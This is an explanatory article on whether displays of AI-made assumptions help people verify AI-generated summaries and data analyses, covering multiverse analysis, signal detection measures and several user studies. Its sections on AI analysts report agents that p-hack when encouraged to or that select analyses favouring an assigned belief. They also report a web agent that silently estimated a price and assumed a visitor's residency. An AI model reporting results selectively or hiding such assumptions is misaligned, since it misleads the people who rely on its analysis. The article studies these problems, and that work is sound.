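# Do interactive displays of assumptions help people verify AI-generated summaries?

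## What an AI summary assumes, and how checking it is measured

Generative AI systems now write summaries of surveys, spreadsheets and documents for people who may never look at the underlying records. A request such as "summarise the customer survey" doesn't specify which months to cover, what to do with unanswered questions, or who counts as a satisfied customer. An assumption is a choice that the request left open and the AI made to complete the task. An assumption display is an interface that shows these choices to the user, sometimes with controls for changing them.

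These displays are meant to improve verification, which means checking an AI output and judging whether it is correct. Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to test whether they do. The results depend heavily on what kind of fault participants had to find and how the experimenters scored them.

### Five ratings, four averages

Suppose a manager asks an AI system for the average of five survey responses on a scale from 1 to 5: 4, 5, 3, a blank and 1. The system has to decide how to treat the blank and whether to keep the 1, which might be an outlier. With two options for each decision, there are four possible answers.

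| | Keep the 1 | Drop the 1 as an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the blank | 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4.0 |
| Count the blank as zero | 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0 |

A summary usually reports one of these numbers without the other three. Each has some rationale. Most spreadsheet software ignores blanks by default. Counting a blank as zero makes sense for a company that treats a missing rating as a sign of failed service. An analyst might drop the 1, suspecting that the customer misread the scale, although five ratings give little basis for calling any of them an outlier.

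Real analyses contain many more choices, and just ten independent yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 different analyses. Human research teams that test the same hypothesis on the same dataset often disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI agents disagreed in much the same way. In that study, 150 autonomous coding agents each tested six hypotheses about market quality on the same ten years of trading data for a single exchange-traded fund. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reports that agents with different models and methodological leanings reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

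Very little of this is visible in a finished report. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers at Stanford University gave AI agents different personas and obtained divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Even so, 86% of the agents' reports passed a methodological review by an independent AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Two reports can therefore be equally sound and reach opposite conclusions, and reading the final text carefully is a poor way to detect a choice that it does not mention.

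### Which check finds which fault

The summary can mislead the manager in three ways. A calculation error is a mistake in carrying out the chosen method. For example, the system ignores the blank and keeps the 1, as the method requires, but prints 3.5 instead of 3.25. An unsupported statement is a claim with no basis in the source, such as "customers complained about slow delivery" when the survey collected only ratings. An ill-fitting assumption is a defensible choice that is wrong for this user. If the manager's company has a rule that blanks count as zero, the manager needs 2.6, so 3.25 is wrong even if it was calculated correctly.

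*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) has two terms that help describe this last case. A task-valid result satisfies the request as worded, and a user-valid result also fits what the particular user knows and needs. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an AI agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that the price it returned matches the website, and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival the school owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher's checks had worked, but they did not cover that assumption.

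| Fault | Rerun the code | Open the source | See the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | Reveals it, if the printed figure differs from the code's output | Reveals it only if the reader recalculates | Helps, by stating which method to recalculate |
| Unsupported statement | Does not reveal it | Reveals it | Does not reveal it |
| Ill-fitting assumption | Does not reveal it: the same choice gives the same number | Shows the blank, but not how the system treated it | Reveals it, if the user knows what they need |

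The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the table suggests. Rerunning code repeats any bug in it, so catching a programming mistake requires an independent calculation. Different faults can also produce the same figure. A system set to ignore the blank but that divides by five instead of four prints 2.6, which is a calculation error. A system that counts the blank as zero also prints 2.6, but the cause is an assumption. The number alone doesn't show which fault occurred. In the first case, a line reading "blank ratings: ignored" beside the figure would expose the mistake to anyone who recalculated the average.

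In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web, to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and three of the six users noticed. Labeling such an estimate turns it from an unsupported statement into an assumption that the user can accept or reject. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

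The agent's assumption about residency differed between sites. Across runs, it consistently assumed the visitor was not a resident at the aquarium, where a visitor must tick a box to claim the residents' price, but was a resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website shows all prices on one page. Both answers are task-valid. A user who generalized from one site would have been wrong about the other, which is a reason to show assumptions case by case rather than in a general notice.

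People also tend to check where checking is easy. In a later experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, nine of twelve participants checked the arithmetic, and participants often missed errors in other parts of the process. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) records data analysts making similarly quick checks, including adding up rows by hand, eyeballing values and comparing a few results with the original table. In the ratings example, all of these checks would catch a 3.5, but none would show that 3.25 rests on a rule the company does not use unless the manager asked what had happened to the blank.

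### Inspecting and varying

People can inspect an assumption by reading it, or vary it by changing it and seeing how the result changes. The manager inspects an assumption when she reads "blank ratings: ignored (1 of 5)" under the average. She varies it when she switches the setting to "count as zero" and the average falls from 3.25 to 2.6. Many interfaces only let people inspect assumptions, and an experiment on one of those provides little evidence about the effect of varying them.

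One reason to expect assumption displays to help is that they could make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its value to them and choose whichever strategy seems most worthwhile. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that one should have rejected or discounted, is then partly a response to the effort that checking takes. On this account, an explanation that takes as much effort to use as doing the task alone will not reduce overreliance, which would explain why many earlier experiments found no reduction. An assumption display should help to the extent that people can read one line instead of forty lines of code.

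Effort is not the only obstacle to checking, because people do not look for choices they do not know about. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues point out that a full record of an agent's actions leaves users to notice decisions they did not think to specify. A list of assumptions solves only part of this problem, because users must still recognise that a listed choice conflicts with their situation and work out the alternatives. For example, "Blank ratings: ignored" is informative to a manager who knows that blanks can also count as zero, but it may seem obvious to someone else.

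Varying an assumption shows the reader both the alternative and its consequence, so the reader learns how much the result depends on the choice. In the ratings example, counting the blank as zero lowers the average by 0.65, and dropping the 1 raises it by 0.75. Making both changes moves it only from 3.25 to 3.0, because the two effects largely cancel. A manager who tried only that combination could conclude that the choices hardly matter, even though the four possible averages span 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results, avoids this mistake but gives the reader much more to take in.

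Some users want to vary the assumptions they are shown. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, the interface listed the agent's assumptions but did not let participants change them. Three of the twelve participants disagreed with listed assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes, and three asked for a way to make such changes affect the task.

Listing assumptions and varying them can also do harm. A neat list may reassure people without prompting them to check anything, and a list that omits the decisive assumption may be worse than no list if readers think it is complete. Varying assumptions risks what statisticians call p-hacking, where an analyst tries many specifications and keeps the one with the most welcome result. A manager who wants a good number can adjust the settings until 4.0 appears and stop there. Experiments need to test whether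 the benefits outweigh these risks, using measures that distinguish catching an error from merely feeling informed.

### Measures of checking

In most experiments on verification, participants see a mixture of correct and wrong outputs and judge each one. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs marked as wrong. The two rates need to be read together, because a person who marks every output as wrong has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%. Overall accuracy combines them into the share of all outputs that a person judges correctly.

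Papers label these measures differently, and sometimes use the same label with opposite meanings. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the probability of accepting correct advice and "false alarm rate" for the probability of accepting incorrect advice, both counted only where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. A high false alarm rate by this definition means too much trust, whereas by the definition in the previous paragraph it means too much suspicion. The abstract of *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "error detection rate" for overall accuracy, since the figure includes judgements of correct items.

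Error localisation is stricter than either rate because the person must name the step where an output goes wrong. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses but doesn't eliminate it. The explanations that Zhou and colleagues used had four to seven steps, so a random guess would pick the faulty step between 14% and 25% of the time. Another measure, hints needed, counts the prompts a person requires before finding an error, which gives partial credit to someone who finds it with help.

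Time is harder to interpret, because a shorter time can mean either that the interface made checking easier or that people stopped checking. Only the detection rate can show which happened. Experimenters also measure time differently. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who studied how people verify answers that an AI had extracted from articles, analysed time for correct judgements only, whereas Zhou and colleagues logged the total time on every item.

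Ratings of ease and confidence record how checking felt, which matters for whether people will use an interface, but they don't measure whether people catch errors. In the third and final study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect answer were more confident with the display of requirements and assumptions than with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. The sample was small, but a designer who measured only confidence would have counted this result as a success.

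All the accuracy measures require someone to know which outputs are wrong. This is easy for a calculation error, but judging whether an assumption fits requires deciding what the user needs, and real users may not have decided. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues noticed that the agent had found only five of six relevant tuna recipes and judged that "probably good enough". Experimenters usually avoid the problem by choosing tasks with a single accepted answer, so the best-measured results concern calculation errors and unsupported statements more than the assumptions the displays are meant to reveal. Where several answers are defensible, some researchers instead use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards a displayed value, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

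### Separating skill from suspicion

An interface can raise the detection rate by helping people tell wrong outputs from correct ones or by making them warier of all outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates these effects. In this theory, each output gives the person an impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The person marks an output as wrong when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is where the person sets the threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this framework suits the human oversight of AI, where detecting errors reliably is crucial.

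The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1 and about 16% gives −1. A d' of 0 means the person cannot distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes an example that applies directly to checking AI outputs. A suspicious reader marks 93.32% of wrong outputs as wrong, along with 30.85% of correct ones. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0. A more even-handed reader marks 84% of wrong outputs as wrong, along with 16% of correct ones. The z values are 1 and −1, so d' is again 2.0. The suspicious reader catches more errors but is no better at telling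 wrong outputs from correct ones.

The formula measures sensitivity alone only if the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that simple yes-or-no judgements cannot test this. It also breaks down when either rate is 0% or 100%, because the z value is then infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of detections and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong outputs and to the number of correct ones, before calculating the rates. With few items, these additions change the rates substantially. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each participant saw only one correct explanation, which is too few to estimate an individual's wariness. Each person's false alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%, which the fix turns into 25% or 75%.

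### How many of the items are wrong

Overall accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are wrong as well as on the reader. The two readers above have equal sensitivity, but if 90% of the outputs are wrong, the suspicious reader scores 91% and the even-handed reader 84%. If 30% are wrong, the suspicious reader drops to 76%, below the even-handed reader, who still scores 84%.

Zhou and colleagues gave each participant ten explanations, nine of them wrong. Someone who marked all ten as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, above the best-performing group's average of 85.6%. The participants evidently did not all do this, and the requirement to name the faulty step would have exposed anyone who did. But when most explanations are wrong, an interface could raise overall accuracy partly by making people more suspicious.

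The study by Irons and colleagues was at the other end of the range, with 30% of answers wrong on average. A participant who accepted everything would therefore have scored 70%. They treated a 70% acceptance rate as the benchmark for appropriate reliance. Missing that benchmark can signal a problem, but meeting it does not prove good judgement, because a person who accepted a random 70% of the answers would meet it and judge only 58% of them correctly. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, but accuracy on the wrong answers did, so reporting only overall accuracy would have missed the main finding.

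The share of wrong items also affects how well people find them. The AI model that Irons and colleagues used made no mistakes on their fifteen questions, so they had to create the wrong answers deliberately. Errors may be similarly rare in ordinary use, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing the proportion of cancerous cells in each block of images. When the proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and misses became less frequent as it rose. Taking a majority vote among seven judgements made misses at 10% more common, because a vote amplifies any error that most of the voters share. Cell images are very different from AI summaries,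 but if the pattern carries over, a detection rate from an experiment with many planted errors will overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

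## Reports that let readers change the analysis

The idea of letting readers vary an author's assumptions is older than generative AI. In *Explorable Explanations*, Bret Victor (2011) proposed "reactive documents", in which a reader changes a number in the text and the conclusions recalculate. In Victor's example, a Californian ballot proposal would add $18 to the annual vehicle registration bill to fund state parks. The reader can drag the $18 figure up or down, and the next paragraph gives new estimates of the parks' budget and attendance. Its wording also changes according to whether the budget would keep the parks open.

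Victor expected readers to check more if checking took less effort, and later work on overreliance proposed the same. A reactive document also has to show the model behind its argument, so readers can criticize the model if it is faulty.

The essay also shows how changing a setting can expose a mistake. In one example, a textbook passage gives a formula for the cutoff frequency of a digital audio filter. When the reader changes the filter's settings, a plot shows that the real peak does not line up with the frequency from the formula, which is only an approximation. Readers would not learn this from the passage alone. But Victor built the example and knew where the discrepancy was, so the example doesn't show whether ordinary readers would find the discrepancy.

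In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that people now apply the term "explorable explanation" to almost any article with interactive pictures. Most of these articles teach a subject, whereas Victor had meant arguments that readers could rebut by changing the underlying model.

### A paper with alternative analyses inside it

*Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses* (Dragicevic, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to research papers. In an explorable multiverse report, readers can use controls inside the paper to switch between alternative analyses of the same data, and the text and figures update to match. The project's website has five examples, each a reworking of an earlier study.

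One such report, Dragicevic's *An Explorable Multiverse Analysis of Durante et al. (2013)*, uses data from a psychology paper that linked women's political attitudes to the combination of their fertility on a given day and their relationship status. Analyzing the raw answers involves decisions such as how to split responses into two groups and which participants to exclude. The report presents these decisions as lists of options within the sentences that describe them, with the 2013 paper's choices selected at first. When a reader who doubts a choice picks another option, the report redraws the main plot and recalculates the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

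Changing the analysis can also show readers that a result is robust. *Re-Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations*, another of the five reports, reanalyses an experiment in which 16 people used physical and on-screen charts. Its findings hold up under the alternative statistical methods that readers can choose.

Both reports show one analysis at a time, so a reader who stops after two or three changes may miss the combination of settings that overturns the result.

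### Running every combination

With multiverse analysis, what readers learn doesn't depend on which options they happen to try. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for the many small choices that turn raw data into a dataset ready for statistics. The analyst lists the decisions and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination and looks at how far the results spread.

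Five decisions with four options each give 1,024 possible analyses (4⁵). A reader who starts from the default in an explorable report and tries each alternative on its own would see only 16 of them, the default plus three alternatives for each of the five decisions. Real totals are often lower than 1,024 because some options are incompatible. For example, the choice of a Bayesian prior applies only to analyses that use Bayesian statistics.

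If all 1,024 results support the same conclusion, that conclusion does not depend on any of the listed decisions. If they differ, the analyst looks for the decisions that explain the difference. The number of results supporting each conclusion depends on how the analyst drew up the list, so the most common result is not necessarily the most trustworthy. An analyst who adds three nearly identical rules for removing outliers, for example, adds hundreds of similar results but no new evidence.

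Writing hundreds of scripts by hand is tedious, and Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *Boba*, built software to do it. The analyst writes the shared code once and marks the places where it could differ, and Boba generates a script for each valid combination. The paper follows a fictional researcher, Emma, who has tested whether a simplified web page layout helps people with dyslexia to read faster. Emma identifies six decisions:

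- which device types to include
- how accurate a participant must be to stay in the sample
- how to define dyslexia
- which statistical model to use
- which fixed terms to put in the model
- which random terms to put in the model

These produce 216 scripts.

Boba draws the decisions as a network of circles. A larger circle means the decision has more options, and a darker blue one means it changes the results more. To calculate the shade, Boba compares the results under each pair of options for a decision, measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and takes the median of those gaps. Emma, who has 216 results, sees that "Device" is dark, clicks on it, and finds that one device option produces only estimates near zero, which gives her one question to ask about her data.

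The shading can appear before all the scripts have finished. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, found that their better sampling methods could accurately estimate the sensitivity of decisions after running 20% of the combinations on average. Sampling matters because published multiverses have a median size in the thousands. They also recommended a different statistical measure for the shading.

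### What is known about readers

These works contribute designs but do not show that readers verify claims better. Liu and colleagues evaluated Boba by comparing code and working through two case studies themselves. The explorable reports show that such papers are feasible, but not whether readers use the controls or reach sounder judgements when they do.

Sarma, Hwang and colleagues (2024) watched people use *Milliways*, a display for readers of someone else's multiverse analysis. Each row of a large grid stands for one analysis, with filled cells showing the options it used and a curve showing its result. Readers can sort the rows, exclude options they consider unjustified, and open the code and data. Five researchers with strong statistical backgrounds each spent about an hour with it, acting as reviewers of a fictional study of social media use and depression among teenagers. The study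 combined four rules for outliers, six measures of social media use and three optional control variables, which made 192 analyses.

Four of the five participants completed the tasks. The fifth, who was used to thinking of multiverses as branching trees, misread the grid. Those four all identified whether to control for physical activity as the decision that mattered most, and called it "visually obvious". They relied heavily on sorting and rarely used the controls for filtering and combining results.

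Finding the decision did not lead the participants to the right option. Sarma and colleagues had generated the data so that social media use and depression both affected physical activity, which makes activity a collider. Controlling for a collider distorts the relationship between its causes, so the correct analysis leaves activity out. The participants questioned both options but were more sceptical of leaving it out. An automatic check would have done no better. When Sarma and colleagues ran the same analyses through Boba and kept those that fitted the data best, all the analyses they kept wrongly included activity.

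This is weak evidence about verification in general, because the study had five experts, no comparison group, and no mix of right and wrong claims from which to calculate a detection rate. The display helped the experts see where the result was fragile, but deciding which option was correct required causal knowledge that the grid did not supply.

### When AI agents run the analyses

Researchers once had to recruit dozens of teams to learn how much analysts disagree. In the best-known project of this kind, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. AI agents now make such comparisons much easier to run.

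*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, reports 4,946 runs of AI agents on three datasets: the red card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. On each dataset, every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so their disagreements could not come from answering different questions. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%.

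The agents worked under one of five sets of instructions, which were neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible, described it as plausible, asked for supporting analyses within normal practice, or openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which agents declared the hypothesis supported differed between those told it was implausible and those encouraged to p-hack by 34 percentage points in the voter data and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with p-hacking instructions and 23% of the neutral ones, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect by itself.

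*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports a larger effect from beliefs alone. Its personas were short paragraphs, each stating a belief, such as that immigration erodes support for the welfare state. Every agent was also told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing personas differed by 0.020. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real link with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained between the agents.

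The amount of searching may explain why beliefs mattered more here. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked the analysis to report. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Another, with the opposite persona, saw essentially the same estimate, attributed it to differences between countries, and added controls for them. Either step looks reasonable in a finished report. A full run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

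### The m-value

A reader who suspects this kind of selection needs to know how unusual the reported result is among the results that other sound analyses would have given. The Stanford team behind *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposed a number for this, the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value holds the analysis fixed and considers what other data might have shown. An m-value holds the data fixed and considers what other analyses might have shown. It is twice the smaller of two shares:

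m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share with a result at or above it)

If 20 of 1,000 sound analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the smaller share is 0.02 and m is 0.04. If the reported analysis were a random draw from the 1,000, m would be that low about 4% of the time.

To estimate the m-value, the researchers had agents generate the comparison set, using a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 60 agents, 20 each with a favourable, a hostile and a neutral persona, and recorded every analysis the agents tried. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed an AI review for major errors. The comparison set cost about $100, and anyone can compare it with any published claim on the same question.

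The team then placed 897 analyses by human researchers within that set. If the humans had drawn their analyses at random from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of those with statistically significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. People may instead have used methods the agents seldom tried, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model absent from the agents' set. The m-value also depends on the agents, personas and prompts used to produce the comparison set, although the human analyses ranked in nearly the same order against a second set from a different AI system.

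A low m-value is a reason to question a result, but it does not make the result wrong. The measure treats analyses that agents choose often as more typical, but a multiverse alone does not support that inference from frequency. The manager whose company counts blanks as zero still needs 2.6, even if few agents would choose that rule.

In the same 4,392 analyses, the choice that most affected the direction of the result was how to measure immigration. Analyses of the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while analyses of the number arriving tended to find the opposite. An assumption display could show this in one line to readers who want to check that particular assumption.

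### Too many alternatives

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What’s a multiverse good for anyway?*, make the main case against giving readers the whole multiverse. Gelman helped to propose the method in 2016, and Hullman helped to build Milliways. The three argue that readers already struggle with the uncertainty in a single analysis, and that hundreds or thousands of loosely organised results make this harder. The number of results can also look like thoroughness and produce false certainty. Criticising hundreds of analyses, each with its own flaws, may be impossible, since even one takes some effort to criticise.

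Researchers who run every combination of analysis choices still have to decide which choices to include, and they can disagree. Orben and Przybylski analysed three datasets this way and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their decisions, ran their own multiverse analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

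Controls also make p-hacking easier, and Boba has a partial safeguard against it. Before judging whether the overall effect is real, the user must confirm a warning, after which the exploratory views are no longer available. This stops an analyst from adjusting the options after seeing the result, but it would not suit a manager reading a summary, who has good reason to go back and forth. A visible record of the settings tried would suit the manager better. One participant in the Milliways study asked for such a log to keep track of progress, and it would also show colleagues how many versions someone had tried before quoting one.

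### Showing only the decisions that matter

One way to handle the large number of analyses is to run them all but show readers only the decisions that change the answer. This requires a sound way to rank the decisions. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DECIDE. For each decision, it groups analyses that are identical except for that decision, measures how far the results spread within each group, and summarises those spreads across the groups. The analyst chooses the measure of spread and the type of summary.

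The ratings example is small enough to work through by hand, with the gap between the two averages as the measure of spread.

| Decision that changes | Choice held fixed | The two averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the blank | Keep the 1 | 3.25 and 2.6 | 0.65 |
| Treatment of the blank | Drop the 1 | 4.0 and 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Treatment of the 1 | Ignore the blank | 3.25 and 4.0 | 0.75 |
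| Treatment of the 1 | Count the blank as zero | 2.6 and 3.0 | 0.40 |

Changing how the blank is counted shifts the average by a mean of 0.825, compared with 0.575 for dropping the rating of 1, so the blank matters more. A manager who started from the reported average of 3.25 and changed one setting at a time would have concluded the opposite, because from there dropping the 1 changes the average more.

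Many researchers instead fit a statistical model that predicts the result from the decisions, and use it to estimate each decision's importance. Rewolinski and colleagues show how this can fail with an invented multiverse of three yes-or-no decisions. Switching either of the first two always changes the result by five percentage points, but whether the result rises or falls depends on the other. Switching the third always changes it by four points in the same direction. A simple regression gave the first two decisions an importance of zero. It ranked the third highest, and so did the random-forest methods they tried. DECIDE ranked all three correctly. The problem also arises in real analyses. On a well-known multiverse about hurricanes with feminine names, a regression explained only about half of the variation in the results.

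Rewolinski and colleagues also applied DECIDE to the fertility data behind the explorable report. The definitions of relationship status and fertility had almost equal importance, at 0.089 and 0.087. About 88% of the importance of the relationship status definition came from its average effect across the other choices, compared with 64% for the fertility definition. The effect of the fertility definition therefore depends more on the other settings, so a reader who switches it once learns less about its general effect.

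Ranking decisions by influence does not always show people what they should see. DECIDE can rank only the decisions that someone has listed, so it leaves out assumptions that nobody noticed. A decision can also be influential because one of its options is indefensible. This is why physical activity was the most influential decision in the Milliways study, and Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of another multiverse in which unjustified models produced much of the variation. Listing such a decision first helps readers who can recognise the bad option but misleads those who think both options are reasonable.

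An assumption's influence also depends on what the reader wants to know. If the manager only needs to know whether the average rating is above 2.5, neither decision matters, because all four averages are above 2.5. If the threshold is 3.1, only the decision about the blank matters. Ignoring the blank puts the average above 3.1 and counting it as zero puts it below, however the rating of 1 is handled. A display built around that question would need to show her only that assumption. Agentic Path Maps tested how many alternatives people can use when the system does not know their question, by showing them one, three or nine analyses.

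## Editable assumptions in AI data analysis: the 2024 Toronto and Microsoft experiment

A multiverse analysis starts from an analyst's written list of decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet has no such list, because the system makes its choices as it writes the code. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes two interfaces that show these choices as text the user can edit, and compares them with an ordinary chat interface. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Microsoft Research, ran this early controlled test of editable assumptions on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

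### What the chatbot had assumed

An earlier study had shown how easily people overlook an assumption. Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science*, watched 14 professional data scientists use ChatGPT on records of emergency medical calls in New York. The March 2023 version they used could not open the file or run code, so it guessed the data's format from what participants pasted into the chat. All 14 had to correct assumptions they had not expected.

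Whether participants noticed an assumption depended largely on whether the code crashed. Three participants received code that expected dates in the wrong format. The code stopped with an error message, and ChatGPT corrected it after receiving the message or a sample date. Another task was to split a column containing the borough, dispatch area and zip code, but some rows had no zip code. For 11 of the 14 participants, the code ran without an error, and they never discovered the missing values in their new zip code column.

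Participants spent an average of 302 seconds writing prompts and only 24 seconds validating the code. They also skipped ChatGPT's written explanations whenever an answer contained code, so users may also skip assumptions written in a paragraph beside the code. In a larger follow-up survey by Chopra and colleagues, 48% of the 98 respondents who had used such tools for data science agreed that ChatGPT's code was easy to verify, and 44% disagreed. In *Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, a later paper on the same work, Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2025) suggested an editable panel showing what the user and the assistant each assume about the data.

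Kazemitabaar and colleagues had already built something similar. They began with a formative study, which informs a design rather than testing it. Fifteen people who regularly analysed data used ChatGPT with Noteable, a plugin that let it run code on uploaded files. Each participant worked on one task, such as cleaning a messy dataset or training a model to predict heart disease. Of their 301 prompts, 57 helped to verify a result and 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. One participant, for example, noticed that the USA was missing from a set of maps and asked whether it was missing from the files too.

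Participants had to work out most of the assumptions from the code. A conversation contained about 20 AI messages, averaging 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation each. People lost track of what the AI had assumed earlier and asked for an undo button. One participant gave up looking for the faulty step and told ChatGPT to ignore all its previous data cleaning and start again.

### One request in three interfaces

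One task in the main experiment was to find the 20 most popular single-genre dramas in a file of Korean television dramas, judging popularity by ratings and votes. The file had two traps. Some dramas had "Unknown" in the genre column, which a program can easily count as a genre, and a few had extreme numbers of votes.

In the chat baseline, the user types the request and the system prints a bulleted list of its assumptions and planned actions, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can view the list, the code and the intermediate tables but cannot edit them. To remove the "Unknown" dramas, the user must send a follow-up message or rewrite the prompt.

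The second interface, Stepwise, divides the task into smaller goals. After loading the file, it might propose keeping only dramas with a single genre. It lists short assumptions under that goal, each paired with an action, and the user can edit, reorder, add or delete them before Stepwise writes and runs the code for that step. It then shows the output and proposes the next goal. A user who sees "Unknown" in the first table can deal with it before the system ranks anything.

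Phasewise, the third interface, covers the whole task in three stages. The first stage shows the columns that the AI selected as relevant, lists its assumptions under each one, and lists its assumptions about what the output should look like. The user can also open a column's statistics. For the genre column, these include a count of each value, so "Unknown" would show up there. The second stage is a plan in numbered steps, some of which are optional and have a tick box. The third stage is the code for the entire task.

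Both new interfaces also let users edit the code directly. A side panel lets them ask what a line does, request a change to it, or run a separate query on the data. If a user edits an earlier stage, the system regenerates every later stage and keeps the old version in a tab.

The baseline also displayed assumptions, so the experiment did not test whether displaying them is better than hiding them. It compared a fixed list, which users could vary only by writing another prompt, with an editable one. The editable list also came with editable code and a side panel, and any difference between the interfaces could be due to these extras.

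### Tasks the AI always failed

The team took six tasks from ARCADE, a set of data analysis problems written by professional data scientists, and altered some of the data to make the tasks harder. Each task contained two difficulties.

| Request | First difficulty | Second difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Five top-rated Nivea products | Nivea has several sub-brands | The ratings column mixes numbers with other text |
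| Most common tag for each anime theme | One cell can hold several themes | Tags and themes use capital letters inconsistently |
| Twenty most popular dramas with one genre | "Unknown" appears as a genre | A few dramas have extreme vote counts |
| Ten best-paid remote positions at US companies | Country codes need cleaning | A ratio column shows which jobs are remote |
| Five films with the highest percentage return | Budgets need cleaning | Missing revenues need calculating from other columns |
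| Three lowest-scoring basketball matches | The AI selects the wrong columns for scores | Scores need combining by game and round |

Only some of these difficulties are assumptions in the strict sense. The request for Nivea products doesn't specify whether sub-brands count, and the request for popular dramas doesn't specify how to treat extreme vote counts. Failing to split a list of themes at the commas is closer to a programming mistake. The experimenters had an expected answer for every task and did not report the two kinds of difficulty separately, so the results do not show whether editable assumptions helped more with assumptions than with programming mistakes.

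Before recruiting anyone, the team ran each task ten times on each interface without human help, and the AI failed every time. Eighteen people then took part. All were proficient in Python and used to analysing data, and 14 used Python daily. Each person used all three interfaces (a within-subjects design) and completed two tasks on each, giving 36 task episodes per interface and 108 in total. The team varied the order of the interfaces but kept the tasks in a fixed order, so that no interface got all the easy ones.

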